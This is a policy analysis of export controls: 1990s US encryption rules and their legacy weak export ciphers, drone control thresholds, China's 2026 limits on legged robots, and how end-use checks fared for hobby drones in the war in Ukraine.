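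The idea came back as key recovery, in which an approved outsider, perhaps a private company, holds the means to decrypt. This time the government offered export permission as an incentive. In November 1996 the president moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. During 1997 and 1998 a company could export 56-bit DES products fairly freely if it promised to develop key-recovery products.

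Moving encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department should have put it under a more lenient law. The State Department could ignore foreign availability under the munitions rules, whereas the Commerce Department had to consider it. The president's order removed that duty for encryption, though the department could still consider foreign products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) reprints the order, in which the president found that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the question could not be argued in court without revealing secrets. The government probably suspected that comparable products were in fact available abroad.

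Foreign governments did not take up key recovery. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it the same year. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) also recounts how a group of leading cryptographers concluded that adding key recovery would make any system less secure, more expensive and harder to use. In September 1998, two months after EFF broke a 56-bit key, the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. By then customers wanted 128 bits, and stronger ciphers were no harder to run than weak ones.

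### Counting foreign products

The industry's best argument was that foreigners could buy strong encryption from other foreigners. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had been counting encryption products since 1993, and by December 1997 it had found 656 foreign ones from 29 countries and 963 American ones. Researchers at George Washington University then updated the foreign part of the list. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) listed 805 foreign products from 35 countries, led by Britain with 139 and Germany with 104. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

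Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of this work. The researchers also found most of their new entries through web searches, so the figure counts products on offer and does not show how many people used them. The National Research Council committee had earlier read the brochures of some foreign products on the older list. A British product accepted one-character passwords, and an Israeli one came with a "super-password" from the vendor. But the committee did not think American security products were any better.

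In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA looked for foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption and found none. Foreign makers sold plenty of separate encryption programs, but nothing that rivaled Microsoft's or Netscape's products. Whether a comparable foreign product existed therefore depended on the user. Someone determined to hide a message could get a good tool from abroad, but an office worker who would encrypt only if the word processor did it automatically had no foreign alternative.

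That gap was starting to close, partly because of the controls. Hoffman and colleagues cite a presidential advisory panel on the German company Brokat, which entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and had half the European market four years later. Even so, the Bureau of Export Administration still claimed in 2000 that only a "small" number of countries could make "highly sophisticated" encryption, without defining the phrase.

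### The campaign and the January 2000 rules

Software companies, civil liberties groups and members of both parties had been pushing for change since the Clipper chip. Their estimates of the economic harm were large but uncertain. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The National Research Council committee had been unable to estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it considered even the lowest estimate, a few hundred million dollars a year, "not a trivial sum".

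Licensing statistics leave out sales for which companies never sought a licence. In the 1999 fiscal year the Commerce Department approved 1,517 encryption applications, refused 20 and returned 212 without a decision. Companies told the committee that they had held back applications after officials indicated in early talks that a licence would be refused. Some would speak only in confidence because they feared trouble with their next licence.

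In Congress, the campaign backed the SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption) bill. More than 250 of the 435 members of the House co-sponsored it in 1999, a majority but short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Five committees approved the bill, but Schneier (1999), in *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review*, notes that two of them, Intelligence and Armed Services, had rewritten it to keep the controls. It never reached a floor vote. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau see this as a way to avoid a statute, which would have taken the decision away from the president. They add that Vice President Al Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support.

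Other pressures also worked against the controls. Europeans had learned of Echelon, an American-led interception network, and many suspected it of commercial spying, so their governments lost interest in matching American limits. The Pentagon wanted to buy ordinary commercial software that was secure. Volunteers around the world were now writing open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and change. A programmer in Finland could add encryption to an American operating system that was exported without it.

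The new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, made little use of key length. A company could export a retail product of any strength after a single review, which officials were meant to finish within 30 days. A product counted as retail if it was sold widely and in volume without being customised for each buyer. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government. Companies could sell non-retail products, such as custom telephone switches, to most commercial customers abroad but still needed a licence to sell them to foreign governments. That July, after the European Union had freed encryption trade among its members and close partners, the United States dropped licence requirements for exports to the same countries.

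The 2000 rules kept controls on the equipment that carries a country's communications, where they could still work because there are few makers and few buyers. Diffie and Landau report in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the NSA accepted the new rules knowing it would lose access to some traffic. When a senator called for new limits after the September 2001 attacks, neither the White House nor his colleagues supported him, and he gave up within weeks.

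### What the weak modes cost in 2015

Software written to satisfy the export rules outlasted them. When a web browser and a website start a secure connection, they agree on which ciphers to use. In the 1990s developers built weak "export" modes into this negotiation so that American products could legally communicate with foreign ones. Nobody needed these modes after 2000, but many programmers left them in.

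In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere published an attack called FREAK. An eavesdropper able to alter traffic could ask a website for a 512-bit export key, and a bug in many browsers, including Apple's Safari, made them accept it. Breaking the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. In 1999, as Schneier reported, a team of cryptographers had needed about 300 computers and seven months to break a number of that size. The NSA's public website still accepted the export mode, and University of Michigan scans found that 36.7% of secure websites with valid certificates did too, as did 9.6% of the secure sites among the million most popular.

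Logjam followed in May and affected almost every browser because it exploited a flaw in the negotiation itself. David Adrian and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that most of the vulnerable servers shared a single 512-bit number. After a one-time, week-long calculation on that number, the team could break any individual connection in about a minute. Among the top million sites, 8.4% of the secure ones were vulnerable. A third attack, DROWN, exploited 40-bit export ciphers in 2016 and threatened about a third of all secure websites.

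Developers patched their software quickly, and there is no public evidence that criminals used these attacks on a large scale. Some of the blame also belongs to those who left obsolete code running for fifteen years. But the weak modes existed only to comply with the law, and in 2015 they exposed Americans as well, even though the law had never formally restricted Americans' own use of encryption.

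### Did the controls fail?

Kehl and colleagues argue that US export controls on encryption led to lost sales and weak products, all to withhold something that any determined opponent already had. By the late 1990s, strong encryption was on sale in dozens of countries and free on the internet, most famously in PGP, an American e-mail program that had spread abroad despite the rules. A copied program works as well as the original, and the hostile governments whose messages the NSA most wanted to read were also the least likely to respect American copyright. Major powers also wrote their own ciphers.

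The controls can also be judged by what officials were trying to do. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that one main purpose was "to delay the spread" of strong encryption and its use. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose, but they wanted most of the world's messages to stay readable for as long as possible. For that purpose, the habits of ordinary users mattered more than the existence of 167 strong foreign products. Even weak encryption would have hampered interception if enough people had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth keeping, and it must be able to read the message to do so.

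They judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Both wanted the controls gone, which makes that judgment more credible. Other opponents agreed. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, called export controls the "most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption. The FBI, which supported the controls, told the National Research Council committee that they might well have slowed sales of encryption inside the United States.

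There is little to dispute about the first forty years, when encryption came in machines from a handful of makers and a control on such a product ought to work. The dispute is about the 1990s, and the evidence that controls delayed the use of encryption then is incomplete. The committee noticed that Americans hardly used encryption either, though they could legally buy any kind they liked. Export rules explain part of that, as the Netscape case shows, but so does indifference. If the rules had been the main obstacle, use should have jumped after January 2000. Instead, Firefox's usage data show that encrypted pages passed half of all page loads only in early 2017, after site owners could get the necessary certificates for free. Diffie and Landau themselves list technical difficulty and weak demand as obstacles alongside political opposition. The controls probably delayed mass use in the 1990s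 by some years rather than decades, but nobody has measured the delay.

Both readings can be right because they concern different users. The controls limited encryption use among people who would use it only if it was on by default, but did very little to stop those who went looking for it. They are a poor precedent for stopping weaponization, since people who want to arm a drone or misuse a model also go looking for what they need, but a better precedent for slowing an army that has to buy in bulk.

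### The same tests for robots and AI models

Legged robots do fairly well on three of the four tests. There are few large makers, copying a robot requires a factory, and the civilian market is still small enough that a control would cost little. They fail on foreign availability, at least for the United States, because the Chinese company Unitree vastly outsells its American rival Ghost Robotics. An American control would therefore mostly restrict Ghost Robotics, while a Chinese control on finished robots could hold for some years.

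Open-weight models look about as hard to control as encryption software was in 1999, and in one way harder. A model file costs almost nothing to copy, comparable models come from both America and China, and the civilian market is enormous. Encryption spread slowly because strong tools were awkward to use unless a big company had built them into its products. A capable model depends less on such companies because it can often write the software needed to use it. Regulators do have one advantage, which is that the largest models need expensive chips, whereas PGP ran on any home computer. Few companies make those chips, and they can't be downloaded.

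## Setting the technical limits for drones and legged robots

On 30 November 2026, China announced an export control on finished walking robots. Judging by the record of encryption controls, it could hold for some years. Its drafters had to decide which robots need a licence and which anyone may ship. Control lists usually make this distinction with numerical limits, such as weight, range or flight time.

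A good technical limit is one that inspectors can measure and manufacturers can't evade with a cosmetic change. It also has to fall between what soldiers need and what everybody else buys. The old 40-bit limit on encryption was easy to measure and hard to evade, but it worked badly because banks want the same long keys as armies. Limits on drones have a similar problem, and governments have been adjusting them for years.

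### Range, payload and endurance

The oldest limits on drones come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its planners took 500 kg as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 km as the distance that would matter in a small region. The MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) still puts complete drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km in Category I, the strictest category. Drones that reach 300 km with a smaller load fall in Category II. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, members are supposed to refuse nearly all Category I exports but decide on Category II exports case by case.

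The regime defines range as the one-way distance an aircraft could fly on full tanks at its most economical, ignoring limits that come from the radio link or from operating rules. A maker therefore can't pass off a 400 km drone as a 250 km one by fitting a weaker radio. Governments can still reinterpret the categories. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat large drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, which made it easier to sell aircraft like the Reaper.

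The Wassenaar Arrangement covers smaller drones and relies mainly on endurance, the time a drone can stay in the air. Until 2026 the matching entry on the US list, 9A012, used the same thresholds. The January text in the Federal Register (2026) covered drones designed to fly under control beyond the operator's unaided sight if they could stay up for an hour or more, or if they could stay up for 30 minutes to an hour and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots). The entry specifies that endurance be calculated for a standard atmosphere at sea level with no wind.

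The gust test was the weak part of the limits. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, advertises 46 minutes of flight for its Mavic 3 and resistance to winds of 12 metres per second (43.2 km/h). The flight time was long enough for the list, but the wind resistance was about 3 km/h too low, so the drone was not on the list. DJI may have tested the aircraft to a round number. But the test covers the wind a drone is "designed" to withstand, which depends on what the maker chooses to certify, and few makers would gain by certifying 47 km/h, just above the limit.

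### The American rules of 2026

BIS eased these controls twice in 2026, after a presidential order on "American drone dominance". In January it let companies send drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. It also opened a licence exception for some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers going to close allies. BIS estimated that the change would reduce licence applications by 30 a year. Either American companies exported very few such drones or, as with encryption, many had stopped applying for licences.

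In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a final rule that raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the gust test. *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026), a summary for exporters, explains that the Bureau made these changes because drones that perform at the old limits are now sold all over the world.

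BIS kept strict controls on any drone that carries certain sensitive thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors, even if it can fly only briefly. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* quotes the bureau's worry that adversaries would otherwise buy "inexpensive, low-endurance drones" and remove the equipment. The 300 km missile limit also remains in place.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), the August rule brought drones that can fly out of sight for only 20 minutes under entry 9A012, though with light controls. An American exporter needs a licence to send one to a handful of places such as Russia, Belarus and Iran. For six more countries, including China and Venezuela, the exporter has to check that no military buyer or use is involved. Rules about the buyer have mostly replaced the performance limit.

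### China's 2023 notices

China issued two notices on 31 July 2023, both effective that September. Notice No. 27, which covers parts, requires a licence for drone engines with a continuous power above 16 kilowatts, and for infrared cameras, imaging radars and target-marking lasers that meet set technical standards. JURIST's *China heightens drone export regulations amid global concerns* (2023) also lists certain radio equipment and civilian anti-drone systems among the controlled items.

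Notice No. 28 put temporary controls, for up to two years, on some finished drones that the permanent list had missed. It covered drones that could fly out of sight for at least 30 minutes and weighed more than 7 kg at take-off or more than 4 kg empty. They also had to have at least one feature such as a device for dropping loads, a very sensitive thermal camera or a radio stronger than civil certification allows. This is a better design than an endurance limit alone, because photographers seldom need features like a device for dropping loads. The Commerce Ministry said that the controls would affect some consumer drones (Zhong 2023, *Ministry*), but a Mavic 3, at less than a kilogram, was far too light to be covered.

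The ministry covered lighter drones with an end-use rule that barred exporters from selling any civilian drone, listed or not, for military purposes. The Japanese export-control centre CISTEC (2023) noted that this went beyond China's usual catch-all for unlisted goods, which it interpreted as covering weapons of mass destruction and terrorism but not ordinary military use. China was also using its power to impose temporary controls for the first time. Beijing revised the drone limits in 2024.

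### Why the FPV drone falls below the limits

A common type of FPV drone flies for perhaps 10 to 20 minutes, carries a kilogram or two and hits targets up to about 20 km away.

| Rule on finished drones | What it covers | Typical FPV drone |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR Category I | 300 km with 500 kg | Far below |
| MTCR Category II | 300 km with any load | Far below |
| Wassenaar endurance limits, used by the US until 2026 | 1 hour, or 30 minutes and strong gusts | Below |
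| US national security controls since August 2026 | 3 hours, or sensitive sensors | Below, unless it carries such a sensor |
| China's temporary controls of 2023 | 30 minutes, plus weight, plus a listed feature | Below |

The new US entry does list it, but only for the light controls described above.

Lowering the flight-time limits in the control lists would not help much. A limit of ten minutes would catch FPV drones, but also almost every camera drone in the shops. Camera drones fly longer because photographers want long flights and need the aircraft back, whereas an FPV drone used as a weapon flies one way and needs no battery for the return. Any limit low enough to catch the weapon would therefore catch most camera drones too.

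Limits on parts could be more effective, since armies need parts in bulk, but the 2023 limits were too high to restrict that supply. The motors on a small FPV drone each produce one or two kilowatts at peak, far below the 16-kilowatt limit. Some thermal cameras for night flying would have come closer to their limit.

### China's limits on legged robots

China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration issued Announcement No. 63 of 2026, which takes effect on 29 December. Wassenaar has no entry written for walking robots, so the drafters had no international thresholds to copy. They set seven criteria for finished machines, and a robot that meets any one of them needs an export licence. The movement limits are looser for robots with wheels on the ends of their legs, presumably because wheels make speed and distance easier to achieve.

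| Criterion | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg with battery, or 65 kg without | The same |
| Temperature | Works steadily at 55 °C or above, or at −30 °C or below | The same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | The same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Maximum range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Longest jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Highest climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

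One- and two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be joined into a controlled machine. A company therefore can't avoid the controls by shipping a four-legged robot as a pair of two-legged halves. The same note covers a large robot that splits into smaller controlled ones. Otherwise, the exemption applies to nearly all finished humanoids.

Several of the criteria are hard to apply. The announcement sets no test conditions for range, although a robot that walks 15 km slowly on a flat floor may cover only half that distance when trotting over gravel with a load. The weight criterion refers to the robot's total weight "under rated load", and it is unclear whether the load itself counts. The word for a radio set, *diantai*, normally means a dedicated transceiver. If it also covered Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios, nearly every robot dog would need a licence and the other six criteria would be pointless.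 The ministry almost certainly means only dedicated transceivers, but exporters will want written confirmation.

### Three robots and the seven criteria

Unitree publishes specifications for all its robots. Two of its four-legged models, the small $1,600 Go2 and the large industrial B2, fall on opposite sides of the technical limit.

| Criterion | Go2 (small) | B2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | About 15 kg: under | About 60 kg: under, unless the load counts |
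| Temperature | No extreme rating advertised | −20 to 55 °C: meets the hot limit |
| Communications | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth: probably under | Probably under in the standard version |
| Top speed | Up to 5 m/s, or 18 km/h: under | Over 6 m/s, or 21.6 km/h: over |
| Range | Up to 4 hours of battery life: close | More than 20 km unloaded: over |
| Longest jump | No length advertised | More than 1.6 m: over |
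| Highest climb | About 16 cm: under | About 40 cm: over |
| Result | Probably free | Needs a licence |

The B2 clearly meets at least four criteria. The Go2 is a closer case than its size suggests. With the larger battery it runs for four hours at best, and over that time it would need to average only 3.75 km/h, a slow walk, to cover 15 km. Whether it can walk for the full four hours needs testing.

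Jumping ability depends on software as much as on motors. In 2023, Ziwen Zhuang and colleagues trained new control software for Unitree's A1, a 12 kg predecessor of the Go2. Without stronger legs, the robot learned to leap 60 cm gaps and climb 40 cm obstacles. Both reach China's new limits. A small robot can thus leave the factory below the limits and reach them after a software update.

The third robot, Unitree's H1, is a humanoid that weighs about 47 kg and walks at up to 3.3 metres per second, or about 12 km/h. The finished H1 needs no licence under the hardware rule because it has two legs and can't be joined into a four-legged machine. It would also fall below the weight and speed limits if they applied.

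The small Unitree Go2 could still carry a weapon. Unitree rates it for a load of about 8 kg, more than an infantry rifle weighs, and soldiers have already armed robots of this size. Recoil makes these robots shoot badly, but they are still dangerous to anyone in front of them.

The Chinese limits are based on whether a robot can walk all day or work through a hard winter, and the Go2 can do neither. These limits make sense if the concern is a foreign army, but an armed group or a lone attacker who wants one robot for one short attack can still order a Go2 online.

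The limits also cover many robots built for harmless uses. Spot, an American robot that inspects power stations, has a top speed under 6 km/h and runs for about 90 minutes, but it can climb a 30 cm step. If Boston Dynamics made it in China, that climbing ability alone would put it on the list.

### Joints and near-limit goods

The announcement also covers leg joints, the drive units that combine a motor, gears and electronics. A joint needs a licence if it has both a maximum torque, or turning force, above 200 newton-metres (N·m) and more than 100 N·m of torque for each kilogram of its own weight. STAR Market Daily's *机器人出口新规发布* (2026) presented these conditions as alternatives, which would have covered far more joints.

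Together the two limits cover only joints that are both strong and light. A 3 kg joint that produces 250 N·m delivers 83 N·m per kilogram and is not controlled, nor is a 1 kg joint that produces 150 N·m. Unitree advertises 360 N·m for the H1's knee and 189 N·m per kilogram for its motor, which implies a joint of about 1.9 kg. To get under the limit at that torque, the company would have to make the joint weigh at least 3.6 kg, which would ruin its performance. The torque-per-kilogram limit is the best one in the announcement, because a maker can get under it only by giving up the performance that the ministry wants to control.

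However, the rule covers only joints "specially designed" for controlled robots, and the H1 is not a controlled robot. Unitree also lists 360 N·m of torque for the B2's strongest joints. If the two robots share a motor, whether its export needs a licence may depend on which robot the engineers designed it for.

Makers will be tempted to build robots that run just under the 20 km/h limit. To address this, the announcement requires exporters whose products fall outside the controls but come close to declare them uncontrolled and enter their actual figures on the customs form. Customs can hold the goods while it questions the entry. The text doesn't define "close", but the Go2, at 18 km/h, surely qualifies. The rule creates paperwork for many harmless robot dogs, but it also gives officials a record of which products cluster just under each limit, and they would need that record to adjust the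 limits later.

### Software and know-how without a size limit

None of these numbers applies to software or know-how. The announcement lists four kinds of software: robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models. Such software needs a licence if it is specially designed for any type of legged robot, including humanoids. The same test applies to ten areas of know-how, including dexterous hands, navigation, movement control and the coordination of groups of robots. The only exemption is for movement control in basic research. The announcement does not mention code that is already public.

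Read strictly, the software control could cover many robots that the hardware rule exempts. A Go2 needs no licence as a machine, but it runs on an operating system that Unitree designed for legged robots, and so does an H1. The announcement leaves unclear whether software installed on an exempt robot needs its own licence. Most commentators assume that the hardware rule governs the whole product. Tian Feng, a Chinese technology analyst quoted in STAR Market Daily, expects no effect on light consumer robots, and the Associated Press's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) describes finished humanoids as broadly exempt. Officials will probably apply the rule this way, since the strict reading would stop exports that they deliberately exempted. It is less clear whether developer tools sold separately, and perhaps software updates, are exempt.

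### What the Chinese limits are for

The ministry's official reason is that the robots can serve military purposes abroad. Its spokesperson named reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) also reports a promise to approve applications that meet the rules. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, partly agrees. She told the Associated Press that China wants to limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign militaries, but that governments also increasingly treat robotics as a strategic technology, like chips and AI.

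A second reading is that Beijing is protecting an industry. *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, suggests that the rules could give China leverage through its dominance of robotics supply chains. The announcement came about two weeks before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Miami. China has already suspended measures against American buyers during trade talks, so robot licences could plausibly become a bargaining chip too.

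The hardware limits fit the official reason fairly well. Armies want satellite links and robots that work at −30 °C. A government that only wanted to protect its industry would be unlikely to have exempted finished humanoids, which rivals can buy and take apart. The controls also hurt Chinese companies. *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (Stan, 2026) reports that Unitree earned 43.65% of its revenue abroad in 2025 and that its shares fell by as much as 9.2% on the day after the announcement.

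A purely military motive may not fully explain the humanoid exemption. The Associated Press attributes it to humanoids' limited military potential, and that potential is limited today. But Reuters reported in September that China's defence industry was speeding up research into military humanoids. If officials expect humanoids to become militarily important, they have chosen to keep allowing their export anyway.

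The software and know-how rules look much more like industrial policy. A dexterous hand or a system for training robot models would do little to help a foreign army scout a street with a robot dog, but it could do a great deal to help a foreign company catch up with Unitree. China's robot makers learned from openly published American research, and Beijing now requires permission to export the equivalent Chinese know-how. The rules also have a military justification, since a foreign arms maker with the know-how could build its own robots and avoid every limit on finished ones. But that would justify controlling the know-how behind large, tough machines, and the announcement covers legged robots of every size.

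The two motives probably explain different parts of the document. Licensing decisions will be better evidence of motive than the text. If European power companies get their B2s within the 45 working days while foreign robot makers wait indefinitely for software, that will be strong evidence of an industrial motive.

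## Checking the buyer and the use: hobby drones in the war in Ukraine

Technical limits can't separate FPV drones from ordinary camera drones, so a government that wants to keep small drones out of a war can leave them off its control list and forbid anyone to sell them for military use. The seller then has to find out who the buyer is and what they plan to use the product for. This check is easy when a power company wants three inspection robots but very hard when thousands of strangers each want a drone that costs about as much as a laptop.

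### The seller's checks

Suppose a trading company in Bangkok asks a distributor in Shenzhen for 200 drones with thermal cameras. The distributor first checks the company, its owners, its directors and the delivery address against the restricted-party lists. It also looks for near matches, because a Russian or Thai name can have several spellings in Latin letters. A listed buyer can pass this check by ordering through a newly registered company that isn't on the lists.

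The distributor then asks for an end-use statement, a signed document that names the final user, the place and the purpose. A dishonest buyer will sign it, but the statement is more useful after the sale, when prosecutors can use the false document as evidence. A seller who never asked for one will also find it harder to plead ignorance.

Next the distributor looks for red flags, which can appear in company accounts. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the Thai trader China Thai Corp. Its revenue was 14,000 baht a year (about $400) from 2020 to 2022, 17.8 million baht in 2023 and 25.3 million baht (about $710,000) in 2024. A distributor that checked those filings before shipping it drones would have had good reason to ask questions.

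If a buyer's answers don't make sense, the distributor should refuse the order or refer it to the authorities. An American exporter can apply for a licence and let officials decide. Chinese law requires exporters to report at once if they discover that the end user or the end use may change.

The last step is a check after delivery. Officials can visit a machine tool a year later because it is bolted to a factory floor, but a drone fits in a rucksack and may already have been destroyed in an attack. When American officials can't complete a check abroad, they can put the buyer on the public Unverified List, which makes later sales to that buyer harder but doesn't recover the drones already delivered.

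### What counts as knowing

These checks matter because end-use rules depend on what the seller knows. The American regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them. China's standard, "should know", is about as broad as written, while the EU's, "aware", is narrower. Since 2024, the EU's sanctions on Russia have also covered people who realise that a deal may help someone evade the sanctions and accept that possibility.

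Even the broad definitions don't cover small retail orders. A shop that sells one Mavic to an individual has no facts to disregard, because a wedding photographer and a volunteer buying for an infantry brigade place the same order. A thousand such purchases can equip many soldiers without a single order looking suspicious. If the shop is in Warsaw or Almaty, the sale isn't an export. The exporter is the customer who later drives the drone across a border and who may never have heard of export control.

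China has tried to narrow this gap through stricter customs declarations. According to Jp¥online (2026), which summarises the Japanese trade body JETRO, a notice on drones that took effect on 30 June 2026 requires exporters to name the foreign recipient and attach contracts and technical documents. Senders of courier parcels and online orders must describe each item's features and use, and enter a ten-digit customs code instead of a four-digit one. Customs will get a much better record of small parcels, but will still rely on the sender's own statement of use.

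### DJI's suspension

The first attempt to keep hobby drones out of the war came from a company, the drone maker DJI. In March 2022 Ukraine's government asked DJI to ground the drones that Russia's army was flying. On 26 April DJI (2022) announced that it would suspend all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations. In Fortune, Gordon (2022) quotes a spokesman who said the company "abhors any use of our drones to cause harm". Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022) reports that another spokesperson would not give a reason for the suspension, but said the review covered the laws of several governments, including China's Export Control Law.

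DJI could stop its own sales in two countries, but dealers in the rest of the world still had stock. Tollast (2025) reports in *Drones*, a study for RUSI, that Ukraine bought through third countries. One Ukrainian drone operator described an attempted purchase in late 2022 that ended in a bidding war with the Russians, which Ukraine lost. In October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister claimed that Ukraine was buying 60% of DJI's production. CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* applies the figure only to Mavics, which is more plausible, though the figure still comes from a politician. In May 2024, two years after the suspension, Ukraine announced the purchase of another 4,200 Mavics.

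Russia also kept obtaining drones. Euromaidan Press, citing the New York Times, puts Chinese sales of drones and parts to Russia at more than $12 million in roughly the first year of the war, often through small middlemen. Some Russian units had so many DJI drones that they were willing to lose the cheaper Mini models while probing Ukrainian jammers. The suspension probably made Mavics more expensive and less convenient to buy, but both armies kept flying drones.

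### The 2024 notice

On 31 July 2024 China's Commerce Ministry replaced its year-old temporary limits, effective 1 September. Ukranews' *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls*, reprinted from the state news agency Xinhua, says the ministry lifted the temporary controls on certain consumer drones. The ministry also revised the standards for thermal cameras and target-marking lasers, and added controls on high-precision inertial sensors, which track an aircraft's motion without satellite signals.

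The ministry kept its 2023 ban on military sales. WorldECR's *China imposes new export controls on 'dual-use' parts* (2024) translates the ban as covering unlisted drones whenever the exporter "knows or should know" of the military use. Article 34 of the Export Control Law sets the penalties, allowing fines of five to ten times the value of a large illegal sale.

Beijing had therefore stopped controlling consumer drones by their technical specifications and was relying only on their intended use. On paper the ban was neutral, since a Mavic for either a Russian or a Ukrainian battalion is for military purposes.

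### Shortages on one side

The effects weren't neutral. CSIS reports that after September 2024 Ukrainian manufacturers struggled to get flight controllers, carbon frames, motors and radio modules. They turned to European intermediaries, and some parts reportedly tripled in price. CSIS describes the rules as restrictions on exports to Ukraine and Russia, but the notice names neither country, and WorldECR's summary of the controlled parts doesn't list frames or flight controllers. So some suppliers were apparently holding back more than the published list required. Tollast mentions reports that Chinese authorities had pressed companies to restrict sales to Ukraine. RBC-Ukraine's *China halts Mavic drone sales* describes Ukrainian units running short of Mavics too by the summer of 2025.

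CSIS says that China shipped $14.5 million of drones directly to Russia in 2023 and only $200,000 to Ukraine, a ratio of about 72 to 1. These figures are often used to show how lopsided the trade was, but they count only direct shipments. Ukraine was buying most of its drones through Europe, and the customs data record those as exports to other countries. Tollast gives the same figures for the first half of 2024, but the newspaper article he cites dates from September 2023, so they must be older.

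The other statistic concerns the fibre-optic cable that some FPV drones unroll behind them, which makes them immune to jamming. Euromaidan Press' *WP* reports that China sent Russia 328,000 miles of it and Ukraine 72 miles. The Insider's *How much are drone coils these days?*, also citing the Washington Post, gives 528,000 km for Russia and 116,000 km for Ukraine in August 2025. The Russian figures agree, but 116,000 km is about 72,000 miles, so someone has added or dropped three zeros in the Ukrainian figure. Russia got either 4.5 or about 4,500 times as much cable as Ukraine, and the smaller ratio is safer to quote.

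The wider trade data support the same conclusion without raising the same puzzle. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, found that China supplied about 58% of Russia's imports in the first four months of 2026. They favour a strong European response, but their account of the early months of the war is useful even to readers who disagree. Chinese exports to Russia fell sharply after the invasion and then rose above their old level. Deryugina and Shepotylo think Chinese firms paused to see how the West would react and resumed exporting when the penalties they had feared did not come.

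### Through Kazakhstan, the Emirates and Thailand

Drones that could not be shipped directly to Russia went through its neighbours. Kazakhstan is in a customs union with Russia, so goods cross their border without customs checks. In 2021 it imported so few drones that they did not appear in its trade statistics, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters. Its reporters thought the 2022 trade data strongly suggested that Kazakhstan had become a transit point for drones bound for Russia. The Moscow Times (2023) reported in September that Kazakh authorities had told Russia they planned to stop the shipments. It also cited customs records showing that Russian companies had ordered at least $100 million of Chinese drones so far that year. That is about seven times CSIS's figure for direct shipments. The two figures may not count the same things, but the difference suggests that much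 of the trade took other routes.

The United Arab Emirates was another route. *Russia's Quadcopter Express*, from the American non-proliferation research centre CNS, traced more than $2.9 million of DJI products to a single entity there. The US Treasury sanctioned Aeromotus, a Dubai reseller, in April 2023. By 2026 attention had moved to Thailand. The Moscow Times (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that Chinese drones were reaching Russia through Thailand, including hundreds of Autel's EVO Max 4T, a nominally civilian model with a thermal camera. Autel denied working with the Russian military and pointed to software meant to stop its drones flying in conflict zones. Thailand's customs chief said the exports had complied with Thai law. That may well be true, because China's ban binds Chinese exporters and Thailand may have no rule against reselling the drones.

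False labels can hide goods, just as shipping routes can. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese engines described as industrial refrigeration units had reached a Russian drone factory. The Insider found that a textile trading company in Tianjin had sent Russia over $10 million of goods declared as bicycles and bicycle parts in the first quarter of 2025. A cable seller had claimed to act for the company. Some of the goods may have matched the declarations, but a customs officer can't easily check this when the container is sealed.

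### The European clause and the game controllers

The European Union tried to deal with rerouting through contracts. Since March 2024, EU exporters selling certain goods to most countries outside the Union have had to include a contract clause that forbids re-export to Russia. The goods include aviation items, firearms and certain electronics that investigators keep finding in Russian weapons. The contract must provide a real remedy for a breach, such as cancellation or a penalty, and the exporter must tell the national authority of any breach.

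The clause gives honest sellers a reason to question buyers and a way out of a bad deal, but it directly binds only the first buyer. Under the European Commission's model wording, that buyer is also supposed to monitor resellers further down the chain, which will be hard for a wholesaler with hundreds of customers. The clause mainly targets the chips and connectors inside drones. It does little about the drones themselves because Europe makes few small ones.

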